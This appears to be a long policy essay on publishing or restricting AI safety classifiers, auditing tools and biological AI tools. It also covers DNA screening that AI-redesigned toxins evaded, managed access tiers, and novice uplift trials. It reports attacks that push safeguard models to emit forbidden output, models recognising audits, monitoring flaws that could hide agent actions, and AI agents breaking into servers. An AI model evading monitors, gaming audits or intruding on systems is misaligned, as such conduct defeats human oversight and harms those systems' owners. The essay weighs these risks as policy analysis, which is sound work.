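ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open tools for online safety, worked with OpenAI for months before the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. It helped identify what developers needed, tested the model, helped write the documentation, and set up a community where users share their experience. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the model as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". OpenAI could raise the price of a hosted service or shut it down, but a platform that builds its moderation around a downloaded copy doesn't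 face either risk. Other companies can also host the model. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding agents from leaking confidential data. Its main classifier is the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, running on Amazon's cloud.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, the company's internal tool, and with general models of the time. In the hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each message and got credit only if it applied all of them correctly. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe content a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

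| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat, a public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training to label content) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The published models do well for their size, but even the larger one fails the hardest test more than half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message takes too much time and computing for a large platform. It also acknowledges that the model's stated reasoning may include invented content that doesn't match the policy, so a moderator shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why the model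 chose a label.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke. When the rules were independent of each other, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set in 38.6% of cases, compared with 54.0% for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5. When some rules had exceptions or conditions, its success rate fell to 2.0%, and GPT-5.5's fell to 35.3%.

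Because outsiders had the weights, they could find out that the model did much better on these harder policies when it checked one rule at a time, with the related rules already laid out. It then got 42.3% exactly right and the smaller version got 28.4%, while the best published classifier from another maker got 6.2%. A small platform can probably get good results by splitting its policy into separate checks, but it will have to run the model many more times.

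### Training to the test

The first objection is that a developer could train a model on Petri's 181 public seeds until it scored well, without making it safer in other situations. This could also happen by accident if the seeds and transcripts ended up in training data collected from the internet. A model might also recognise a Petri audit by its style, even in a scenario it had never seen. When Anthropic compared the original auditor's messages with human chats, it found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

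Supporters can reply that a tester can publish the program and keep the scenarios private. The scenarios are only written instructions, so they are easy to replace. AISI did something similar when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software projects without permission. It generated 100 new scenarios, ran them through an internal version of Petri and included five examples in its report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026).

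This answers the objection well, but it gives up some benefits of openness because outsiders can't check scenarios they haven't seen. It probably makes sense to use public seeds for improving methods and fresh private ones for judging a new model.

### Rehearsing against the filter

Publishing a filter also helps people who want to get past it. An attacker with a copy can try any number of wordings in private and read the filter's reasoning each time, without risking an account. In OpenAI's own tests, its gpt-oss-safeguard models were worse than the models they were built from at resisting user messages designed to make them output a phrase that their standing instructions prohibited. The smaller model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for its base model, and the larger one resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0%. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting and considers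 the weakness less important in a filter that doesn't talk to users. But a filter still processes what users write, so developers should check whether a message can make it assign the wrong label.

An attacker who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't get the policy that a particular platform has written, or learn what other checks the platform runs. Defenders can also use the model to rehearse attacks and fix the weaknesses they find. This argument for release is weaker for platforms that publish detailed rules, since an attacker could use those rules to closely imitate the policy.

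Mozilla has found a compromise. It published its scanner with 179 test attacks from the community and six from its bug bounty programme, but it reserves nearly 500 newer attacks, not yet public, for customers of its paid edition. The delay leaves time to fix the weaknesses, although only paying customers get the early warning.

The objection matters less for ordinary moderation filters than for the safeguards on a powerful biological model. A forum can delete an abusive post that gets through, but nobody can take back a dangerous answer about biology. The case for publishing moderation filters is therefore much stronger.

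### Keeping a donated tool working

A company that gives a tool away may stop paying people to maintain it, and testing software needs constant maintenance because the models it connects to keep changing. Meridian Labs has continued to update Petri since Anthropic handed it over, reaching at least version 3.0.9. Its change log includes a fix for tool descriptions that Gemini and Grok models had rejected, and another that stops an audit from crashing when the judge refuses to score a transcript.

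Wide use can help with a tool's upkeep, because organisations that depend on it have a reason to keep it working. AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. METR, another evaluator, built its platform on Inspect and contributes improvements.

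But some of the work still depends on insecure funding. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a project page on the donation site Manifund, a contributor asks for money to cover one more month while looking for long-term support. Meridian had based parts of two software packages on this person's work. Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 ready-made tests, also has a Manifund page, *Inspect Evals*, which lists AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and METR among the library's users. The objection is therefore partly right, because heavy use brings in volunteers and code but doesn't reliably pay anyone's salary.

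The release of gpt-oss-safeguard's weights is irrevocable, so users can keep running the model and rewrite their policies as new kinds of abuse appear. But the model won't get better at reasoning unless someone trains a new version, which the release doesn't guarantee.

### What companies publish and what they keep

Publishing a general-purpose safety classifier is now common. *TRACE* (2026) lists downloadable models from Meta, Google, Nvidia and others. Of these, only OpenAI's explains its decisions, and only a few let users define their own risk categories.

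Companies are less willing to release the systems that guard their own products. OpenAI has kept Safety Reasoner private. The tool checks the output of OpenAI's image and video generators and reviews sensitive conversations about biology and self-harm. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing to this kind of safety reasoning. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard, the model it published, an open-weight version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, while ROOST described it as a model already in use in major products. The internal tool scored about six points higher than the published model on the hardest test. OpenAI gave no reason for keeping it private, but it may want to keep attackers from practising on a copy, protect a commercial advantage, or both.

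Anthropic has made a similar distinction. Petri and Bloom test how models behave, and are separate from the filter that stops Claude Fable from answering risky questions about biology.

Outsiders can sometimes examine a system that its developer keeps private. METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The public got a summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Companies worry that visiting evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, which is a fair reason for some secrecy. But secrecy leaves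 the public least able to check the safeguards on the most capable models, where a failure could do the most harm.

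## The case for controlled sharing by an independent body

Some tools are too risky to publish but useful to more people than a single company or government is likely to supply. Supporters of controlled sharing want an independent body to hold these tools and decide who gets them. The company that made a tool could advise on its risks, and a government agency could apply to use it, but neither would have sole control over access. The body could also set different conditions for parts of the same study. It might publish a summary, share the data with researchers who identify themselves, and limit the software to a smaller group with a good reason to run it.

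Medical research already works roughly this way. Carter and Butchello point to UK Biobank, a store of volunteers' health and genetic data, where a committee oversees applications to make sure users are genuine researchers. The scientists who called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data have the same precedent in mind. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes one of them, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who said legitimate researchers should have access but nobody should post such data where no one can track who downloads it.

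Supporters want the gatekeeper to be independent partly because users may not trust the alternatives. Under trusted access, a company with something to sell decides who gets access. Government control can also deter users. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that international users might find it difficult to take part in a platform run by a US national laboratory. One said that scientists might not want to identify themselves if their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) nevertheless argues in a memo for federal infrastructure to manage access to US biological data. A government has a good claim to run the checks on data it holds, but a weaker claim to run them for a tool meant for laboratories around the world.

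### How the NTI framework rates a tool

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published its framework in January 2026. Carter and Butchello based it on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop. The framework is voluntary guidance meant to balance security against fair access.

A developer starts by asking how someone could misuse the tool. The framework divides biological AI tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation, and describes possible misuse for each. The developer then looks for three features that may justify a higher rating:

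- The model uses new experimental data that isn't public, especially data about pathogens.
- It can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, and laboratory tests have confirmed some of them.
- It works across a wide range of organisms.

Ideally, specialists who know how weapons programmes succeed or fail would help with the rating, but many developers have no access to them. Their help matters because a one-level difference in the rating can decide whether users face any checks. A month after the framework came out, Jaime Yassif wrote on NTI's website that NTI planned to define the levels more clearly and then build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

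### What users have to show

The rating determines what a user must prove and whether they may share the model.

| Risk level | To download the whole model | To use a hosted version | Passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | No checks | No checks | Anyone |
| 2, low | Working email or phone number, and a link to a relevant institution or group | No checks | Only to other identifiable, legitimate users |
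| 3, medium | Stronger proof of identity, a link to the scientific community and a reason for access | Same as a level 2 download | No |
| 4, high | All of the above, plus documents for a specific project | Same as a level 3 download | No |

The protein-interaction model, the level 1 example, can go online under an open licence without review. Managed access for a tool like this would cost money and slow research for almost no gain in safety.

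By contrast, a vaccine researcher who wants a full copy of the level 4 example, the model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, might have to show government identification or join a video call, point to published work, and provide a grant document. The reviewer could also call a colleague who knows about the project. The researcher would then sign a licence that bars sharing the model. For a hosted version, the researcher wouldn't have to document a project, and the host could screen requests that involve dangerous pathogens.

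The hosted version is probably enough for most vaccine researchers, and some hosts let users train a model further on their own data. Some researchers need the full model, for instance to check a published result. Carter and Butchello want reviewers to accept that as a legitimate reason whenever possible.

Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those DNA manufacturers often make when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin. Manufacturers may ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The difference makes sense because a manufacturer ships physical material, while an AI tool provides only information that somebody still has to turn into a working organism or protein.

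### Who would host and pay

Developers can run these checks themselves, but small university groups often lack the staff to keep them up for years. Carter and Butchello therefore favour shared platforms that would host many tools under the same rules. They want funders to pay for new platforms where needed, and to give free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

A platform could grow out of an existing community, such as the research groups that share a funder. Membership would then serve as part of the vetting. The vaccine funder CEPI has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. Alternatively, a new independent platform could be open to many kinds of users, and could let them compare similar tools and help them get started.

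Carter and Butchello think the community model may suit high-risk tools best, because reviewers need to know about particular people and projects. They see the new independent platform as most relevant to lower-risk tools. Their framework therefore only partly supports having one independent gatekeeper for the most dangerous items. The best evidence that an independent body can handle dangerous material comes from the Microsoft-led study behind IBBIS's tiered access scheme.

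### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that it might still work but would evade DNA screening. They used ricin as their example and worked only on computers. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they asked two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run thousands of redesigned versions through their screening.

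Ticong (2025) reported in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that screening missed up to 100% of the AI-designed toxin variants. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tested 10,000 variants and caught almost none, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. When Horvitz took the findings to the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told him that he probably shouldn't distribute the paper.

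The team followed the usual practice for a serious software flaw: tell the people who can fix it, and keep it confidential until they have. Besides Microsoft, the two manufacturers and RTX BBN, the team included the screening company Aclid, the research organisation Battelle, a scientist at the University of Birmingham, and the biosecurity nonprofit IBBIS. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two.

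That fix might have worked only for ricin, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It generated a few hundred to a couple of thousand variants of each, roughly 70,000 in all, and ran them through four screening tools. It used computer predictions to identify the variants most likely to still work, which are the ones screening most needs to catch.

Before the repairs, results varied widely between tools, and in some cases a tool flagged barely any of the variants likely to work. Afterwards the tools caught 97% of these variants on average, according to the team's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The team had already told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the weakness and where to get the updated software in about July 2024.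 The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

The 97% figure is encouraging, but it is an average across tools, so a manufacturer with a weaker tool would catch fewer variants. It also depends on computer predictions about which variants would work. Nobody made any of the redesigned toxins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

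Later work has been mostly reassuring. A laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the repaired software. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the four repaired tools a harder test. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved when upgraded. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they found no replacement ready for use.

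James Diggans of Twist Bioscience would like to see a study like this every six months. Each would produce more data that defenders need but researchers can't safely publish.

### How IBBIS shares the data

Finding and fixing the weakness took much less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann said that the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release the information. Some advisers wanted full disclosure so that others could build defences, and some wanted the team to share nothing.

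The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The journal had a fair point, since other scientists can't check a result without knowing how it was obtained. But the instructions for reproducing this result were also the part most useful to an attacker.

The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to IBBIS. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the team had sorted this material into three tiers. The first holds the redesigned protein sequences. The second adds which sequences the screening software flagged, which would be considerably more useful to an attacker. The third holds the code. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would make an attack easier than it already was. This comparison also helped the team publish more, and the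 *Science* paper includes a lot of information that the preprint left out.

Researchers who want the restricted material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable affiliation and a reason for access should find the requirements easy to meet. IBBIS gives rejected applicants a list of reasons and invites them to respond if they think it has made a mistake. OpenAI doesn't promise GPT-Rosalind applicants anything as specific. However, IBBIS applicants don't get an independent appeal, because their response goes back to IBBIS.

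Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the scheme is meant to last. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS has to stop. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and run the programme permanently, but didn't state the amount in its announcement. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information.

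IBBIS is independent of Microsoft, but Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists Alexanian among the contributors, so IBBIS helped produce the study whose data it now guards. Microsoft led the study and paid for the scheme. The endowment should protect IBBIS from pressure better than a yearly grant would, because IBBIS doesn't have to ask for a renewal. IBBIS also has no product revenue that depends on whom it approves.

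The scheme is still in use, since IBBIS also holds the data from the 2026 follow-up. But there don't seem to be any public figures on how many requests IBBIS has received, granted or refused, or on how long reviews take. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether access is as easy for legitimate researchers as Alexanian hoped. IBBIS could publish yearly totals without naming applicants.

### Delay

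Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, warns in its *Request for Research Access* that approval to work with restricted keywords or sequences on its platform may take up to 30 days. Someone who wants to repeat a published study can wait a month, but that delay could seriously harm a team's response to an outbreak. A platform could reduce the problem by approving teams likely to respond to outbreaks in advance.

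The long delay in the Paraphrase Project did less harm than it might seem, because manufacturers got their fixes well before publication. Researchers outside the group had to wait, and some of them might have found further weaknesses. Wittmann hopes other teams will now move faster because they have an example to follow. The screening industry is also preparing for the next case. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium that has written data-sharing agreements and is setting up a permanent working group to handle newly discovered weaknesses.

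Controlled sharing can also come too late. The Paraphrase team built its method from open-source tools, which no committee can withdraw. Yassif accepts that removing pathogen data already on the internet would probably fail and could harm public health work. She would focus instead on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the next few years to train stronger models.

### Thin funding

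Most developers of risky tools don't have a company like Microsoft to endow a review committee. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about the cost of cloud computing, staff time to check users, and lawyers to write the agreements. National laboratories already had the staff and computers, which is an argument for letting governments host some tools despite the problem of trust.

Money for computing wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) examines a related proposal for tamper-evident records of how people design biological sequences with AI. It concludes that the technology is mature, and that the bigger obstacles are the lack of an organisation to run the shared system, the uneven burden it would place on researchers, and institutions' little capacity to review the records.

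The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how an independent body can still depend on companies. It is a nonprofit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a government announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*. The companies' share consists of computing, model credits, model access and technical support. These will help the lab develop defences, but a body that mainly reviews applications needs cash for salaries.

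### Favour towards known institutions

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A university email address or a long list of publications is easy to check, but many honest researchers have neither. Relying on existing communities could make this worse. One small foundation in the case studies had no formal checks because it had worked mainly with people it already knew. Newcomers have little chance to show that they belong under such an arrangement.

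The remedy is to accept several kinds of evidence and have a person weigh them. Under the NTI framework, an applicant without an institutional email address can show that they belong to a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of their affiliation. IBBIS will also consider a good explanation from someone who currently has no affiliation. The lighter checks for hosted tools also help. These rules are sensible, but reviewers could still apply them too cautiously.

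### Reviewers' liability

Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve someone who later causes harm, people will blame them and may sue, whereas hardly anyone will notice the useful research that a refusal prevented. Two of the organisations in the NTI case studies, a foundation that shares datasets and an international funder of vaccine work, were already worried about legal liability.

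Standard licences would make clear what users may do and what the host has to check, and Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for templates. But a licence can't settle who would be responsible for an outbreak, and a small nonprofit could never compensate the victims.

Clear instructions from a public authority might reassure reviewers more. One US national laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the US population. Its government sponsor told the lab to restrict the model to federal agencies, and the team said the decision would have been much harder without that guidance. The restriction also made the results hard to publish, because few journals would accept work based on a model that others couldn't use. For tools with more users, a government could set the minimum checks and promise legal protection to reviewers who carry them out, while leaving individual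 decisions to the independent body.

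## Whether open release helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a tool gives it to both attackers and defenders, and most people on both sides of the debate accept that honest users far outnumber dishonest ones. They disagree about how much harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools, and whether that harm outweighs the good done by defenders who wouldn't get the tool if it were restricted.

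Two common arguments, that a tool is dangerous and that it has thousands of honest users, are not enough to settle whether to release it openly. Releasing a dangerous tool may add little harm if attackers already have something as good. The honest users are a weak reason to publish it if vetting would let nearly all of them in.

Restriction sometimes stops defenders. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company wanted AI help investigating. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, safeguards on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open models "broaden defensive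 capability".

CBS News also reports a case that supports keeping models closed. Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. Anthropic could hardly have spotted this if the users had been running the model on their own computers.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Release is better than restriction when

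D × g > p × H × (1 − a)

The left side is the gain from openness, where D is the number of extra defenders it reaches and g is what each of them gains in a year. The right side is the expected loss, where p is how much the release would raise the yearly chance of a disaster if attackers had no substitute, H is the harm that disaster would cause, and a is the share of the capability that attackers can already get elsewhere.

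All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose open release would increase the number of defenders using a biology model from 100 to 2,000, and each would gain $50,000 a year from it. The 1,900 additional defenders would gain $95 million a year in total. Suppose release would also add a 0.01% yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million a year. Restricting the model would then be better by $5 million a year. But if attackers could already get half the capability elsewhere, the expected loss from release would fall to $50 million, and open release would be better by $45 million a year.

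| Invented case | Yearly gain from release | Expected yearly loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model with no substitute | $95 million | $100 million | Restrict |
| Attackers can already get half the capability | $95 million | $50 million | Release |
| Attackers and defenders can both get half | $47.5 million | $50 million | Restrict |
| Auditing program | $9.5 million | $0.1 million | Release |

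The third case shows a weakness in the argument that a capability is "already out there". If the excluded defenders can use the same substitute, they also gain less from the release, and restriction is again slightly better. Supporters of release therefore need to show that the substitute is more useful to attackers than to defenders. This may sometimes be true, since an attacker might make do with a crude tool while a public laboratory needs a reliable one.

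For the auditing program, the assumptions in the table are that 1,900 extra users gain $5,000 each and that release adds a 1% yearly chance of an incident costing $10 million. The gain is 95 times the expected loss, so it would still be larger even if any of these numbers were badly wrong. Critics of open release point out that publishing a test can make it less reliable, but this reduces the gain and doesn't create a risk of catastrophe.

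### Where expected values mislead

The conclusion about the biology model is much less secure, because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate p. If p were 0.001%, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the benefits of release would easily exceed it. If p were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and release would be reckless. Reasonable people could hold either view, so for a model like this the rule is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it.

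Expected-value calculations also equate a rare disaster with a smaller loss every year. A society can pay $100 million every year, but it may not recover from losing $1 trillion and a great many lives at once. In *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint, Nageswaran opposes a general ban on open models because honest users find flaws and build protections, and because society can usually deal with a harm after it happens. He makes an exception for biology because a man-made pandemic might not leave society that chance.

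Small risks also add up. If a hundred releases each add a 0.01% yearly chance of disaster, together they add about 1%. Each developer can point to the previous release as proof that the capability is already available, so every release looks nearly harmless while the total risk grows. A government would need to assess the whole series, because no single developer has a reason to.

But restriction can also lead to catastrophe. A laboratory that failed the vetting might otherwise have caught a natural outbreak early. A cautious rule based only on the disasters a release might cause would be biased towards secrecy, because a release might also prevent disasters.

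### Two trials with novices

The best evidence on what attackers might gain comes from uplift studies that compare how beginners perform on biological tasks with and without AI. Two came out in February 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

The larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

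The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded.

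The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had designed it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people than in the internet group completing the step at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models helped novices a little and were very unlikely to have helped them tenfold.

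*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. The study gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Four of the tests also had scores from experts who had used the internet but not AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

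Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the study's written and multiple-choice questions. AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where novices without it scored 58.2% and those with it 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping novices find and interpret the right information.

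Of the participants with AI, 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. If hosted models were already answering the questions those safeguards were meant to block, publishing an equally capable model would have added less harm than a comparison with the internet suggests. Some models, such as Claude Fable, now have stricter safeguards.

### Why the trials differ, and what has changed since

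The two studies measured different things. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, separates help with information from the ability to carry out an experiment. AI agents have become good at planning and running structured workflows, but they still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and with physical results that are hard to interpret. A novice at a computer can score a point by copying a correct answer, but one at a laboratory bench has to learn to carry it out. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

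Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the AI group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the correct ones. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Better training for users, or a better model, could narrow the gap between the two results.

The models in both studies are now more than a year old. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, tried two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both beat every human expert's score on its tests of biological knowledge, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with PhD biologists. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, had mixed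 results on tasks that needed creativity, and couldn't complete the whole process.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* combines several tests into one index, which has kept rising with each generation of models. SecureBio also concedes that harm in biology requires physical work, and expects the danger to grow gradually instead of appearing at a clear threshold. Today's models would probably help novices more than the mid-2025 models did, but scores on computer tests can't show how much more they would help in a laboratory.

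Both trials compared AI with the internet alone, but the break-even rule depends on how much a new model adds to the open models that people can already download. For a general model today, the added effect is likely to be smaller than the effect of having AI rather than none.

### How many biological tools are already open

Narrower design tools are a separate source of risk. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to count them for the *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced for their maturity, their availability and what they could do if misused.

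RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* puts 13 of 57 tools in the red category of highest concern and 15 in the amber category, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The rest, about half, needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools are open source, so anyone can already copy at least eight of them.

This count supports both sides. Restricting a new tool adds little protection if an open one does the same job, and some of the red tools may have close open equivalents. But the tools do different things, so the eight open ones don't make every other capability available. The index also rates potential for misuse and doesn't show that a tool would help someone cause an outbreak. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) cites an estimate that developers ran biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5% of biological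 model releases, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed such testing.

### Whether others can reproduce a restricted tool

A restriction also loses its value if someone else can build the same tool. This happened with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein model. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* notes that an open-source competitor, Boltz-1, came out six months later. According to Righetti and colleagues, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it in four months and matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

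AI agents could make this kind of work faster and open it to less skilled people. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that agents may become able to approximate restricted tools from published papers, public data and open-source software. It also expects them to help users recover capabilities that developers had removed for safety. The brief presents these mainly as risks to investigate and calls for tests of whether agents can rebuild closed tools from public sources.

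The direct evidence is limited. Righetti and colleagues report that an agent helped a person with no experience in biology partly restore a capability that one tool's makers had withheld, though they judge the added risk low because better public models already exist. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on choosing and running existing tools. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could run the two tools in the study, though most couldn't do so consistently, and the closed models often refused. Building a tool is harder than running one, so an agent that makes mistakes running tools probably can't yet be trusted to build them.

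Data may be harder to reproduce than code. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, the previous version, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The public database of protein structures used to train it took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* also calls data a critical bottleneck and predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary tools.

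This suggests that a restriction will last longest when a tool depends on experimental data that nobody else has. Carter and Butchello's framework already treats such data as a reason for a higher risk rating. For a tool trained on public data, restricting access may delay a determined group by only a few months, and the delay will shrink as coding agents improve. In that case, protecting new datasets and screening DNA orders would make more sense, because an attacker can't easily recreate the data or the DNA with software.

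### How long a restricted model stays ahead

For general models, the closest measure of how long a restriction stays effective is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026, using an index that combines many capability tests. It had found a gap of about three months in October 2025.

The four-month estimate of how far open models lag is probably too low. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up even if the statistical evidence is weak, and that AI companies hold back some of their strongest models. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities, because their developers can train on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones but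 eight to ten months on those with private questions.

The gap also depends on the subject. AISI found that two leading open models matched closed ones released four or five months earlier on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks; the gap in its 2025 tests was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result, from October 2026, of six to seven months in cybersecurity. None of these figures measures biology directly, so four to ten months is only a rough guide to how long a restricted biology model would stay ahead.

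Once an open model catches up, it has the same capability but much weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. In July 2026, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued that the open models then coming from China didn't seem capable of much damage, that a ban would be impossible to enforce, and that governments should prepare for stronger models.

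If an open rival arrives after six months, restriction prevents only six months of added harm but also denies excluded defenders only six months of benefit, so a short lag isn't in itself a reason to publish. The lag matters more for what defenders can finish before the rival arrives. The Paraphrase Project's first repair to DNA screening software took a week or two, so even four months could be valuable for similar work. A new vaccine would probably take much longer, and a defender's head start may end before the vaccine is ready.

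### What would settle the question for each kind of tool

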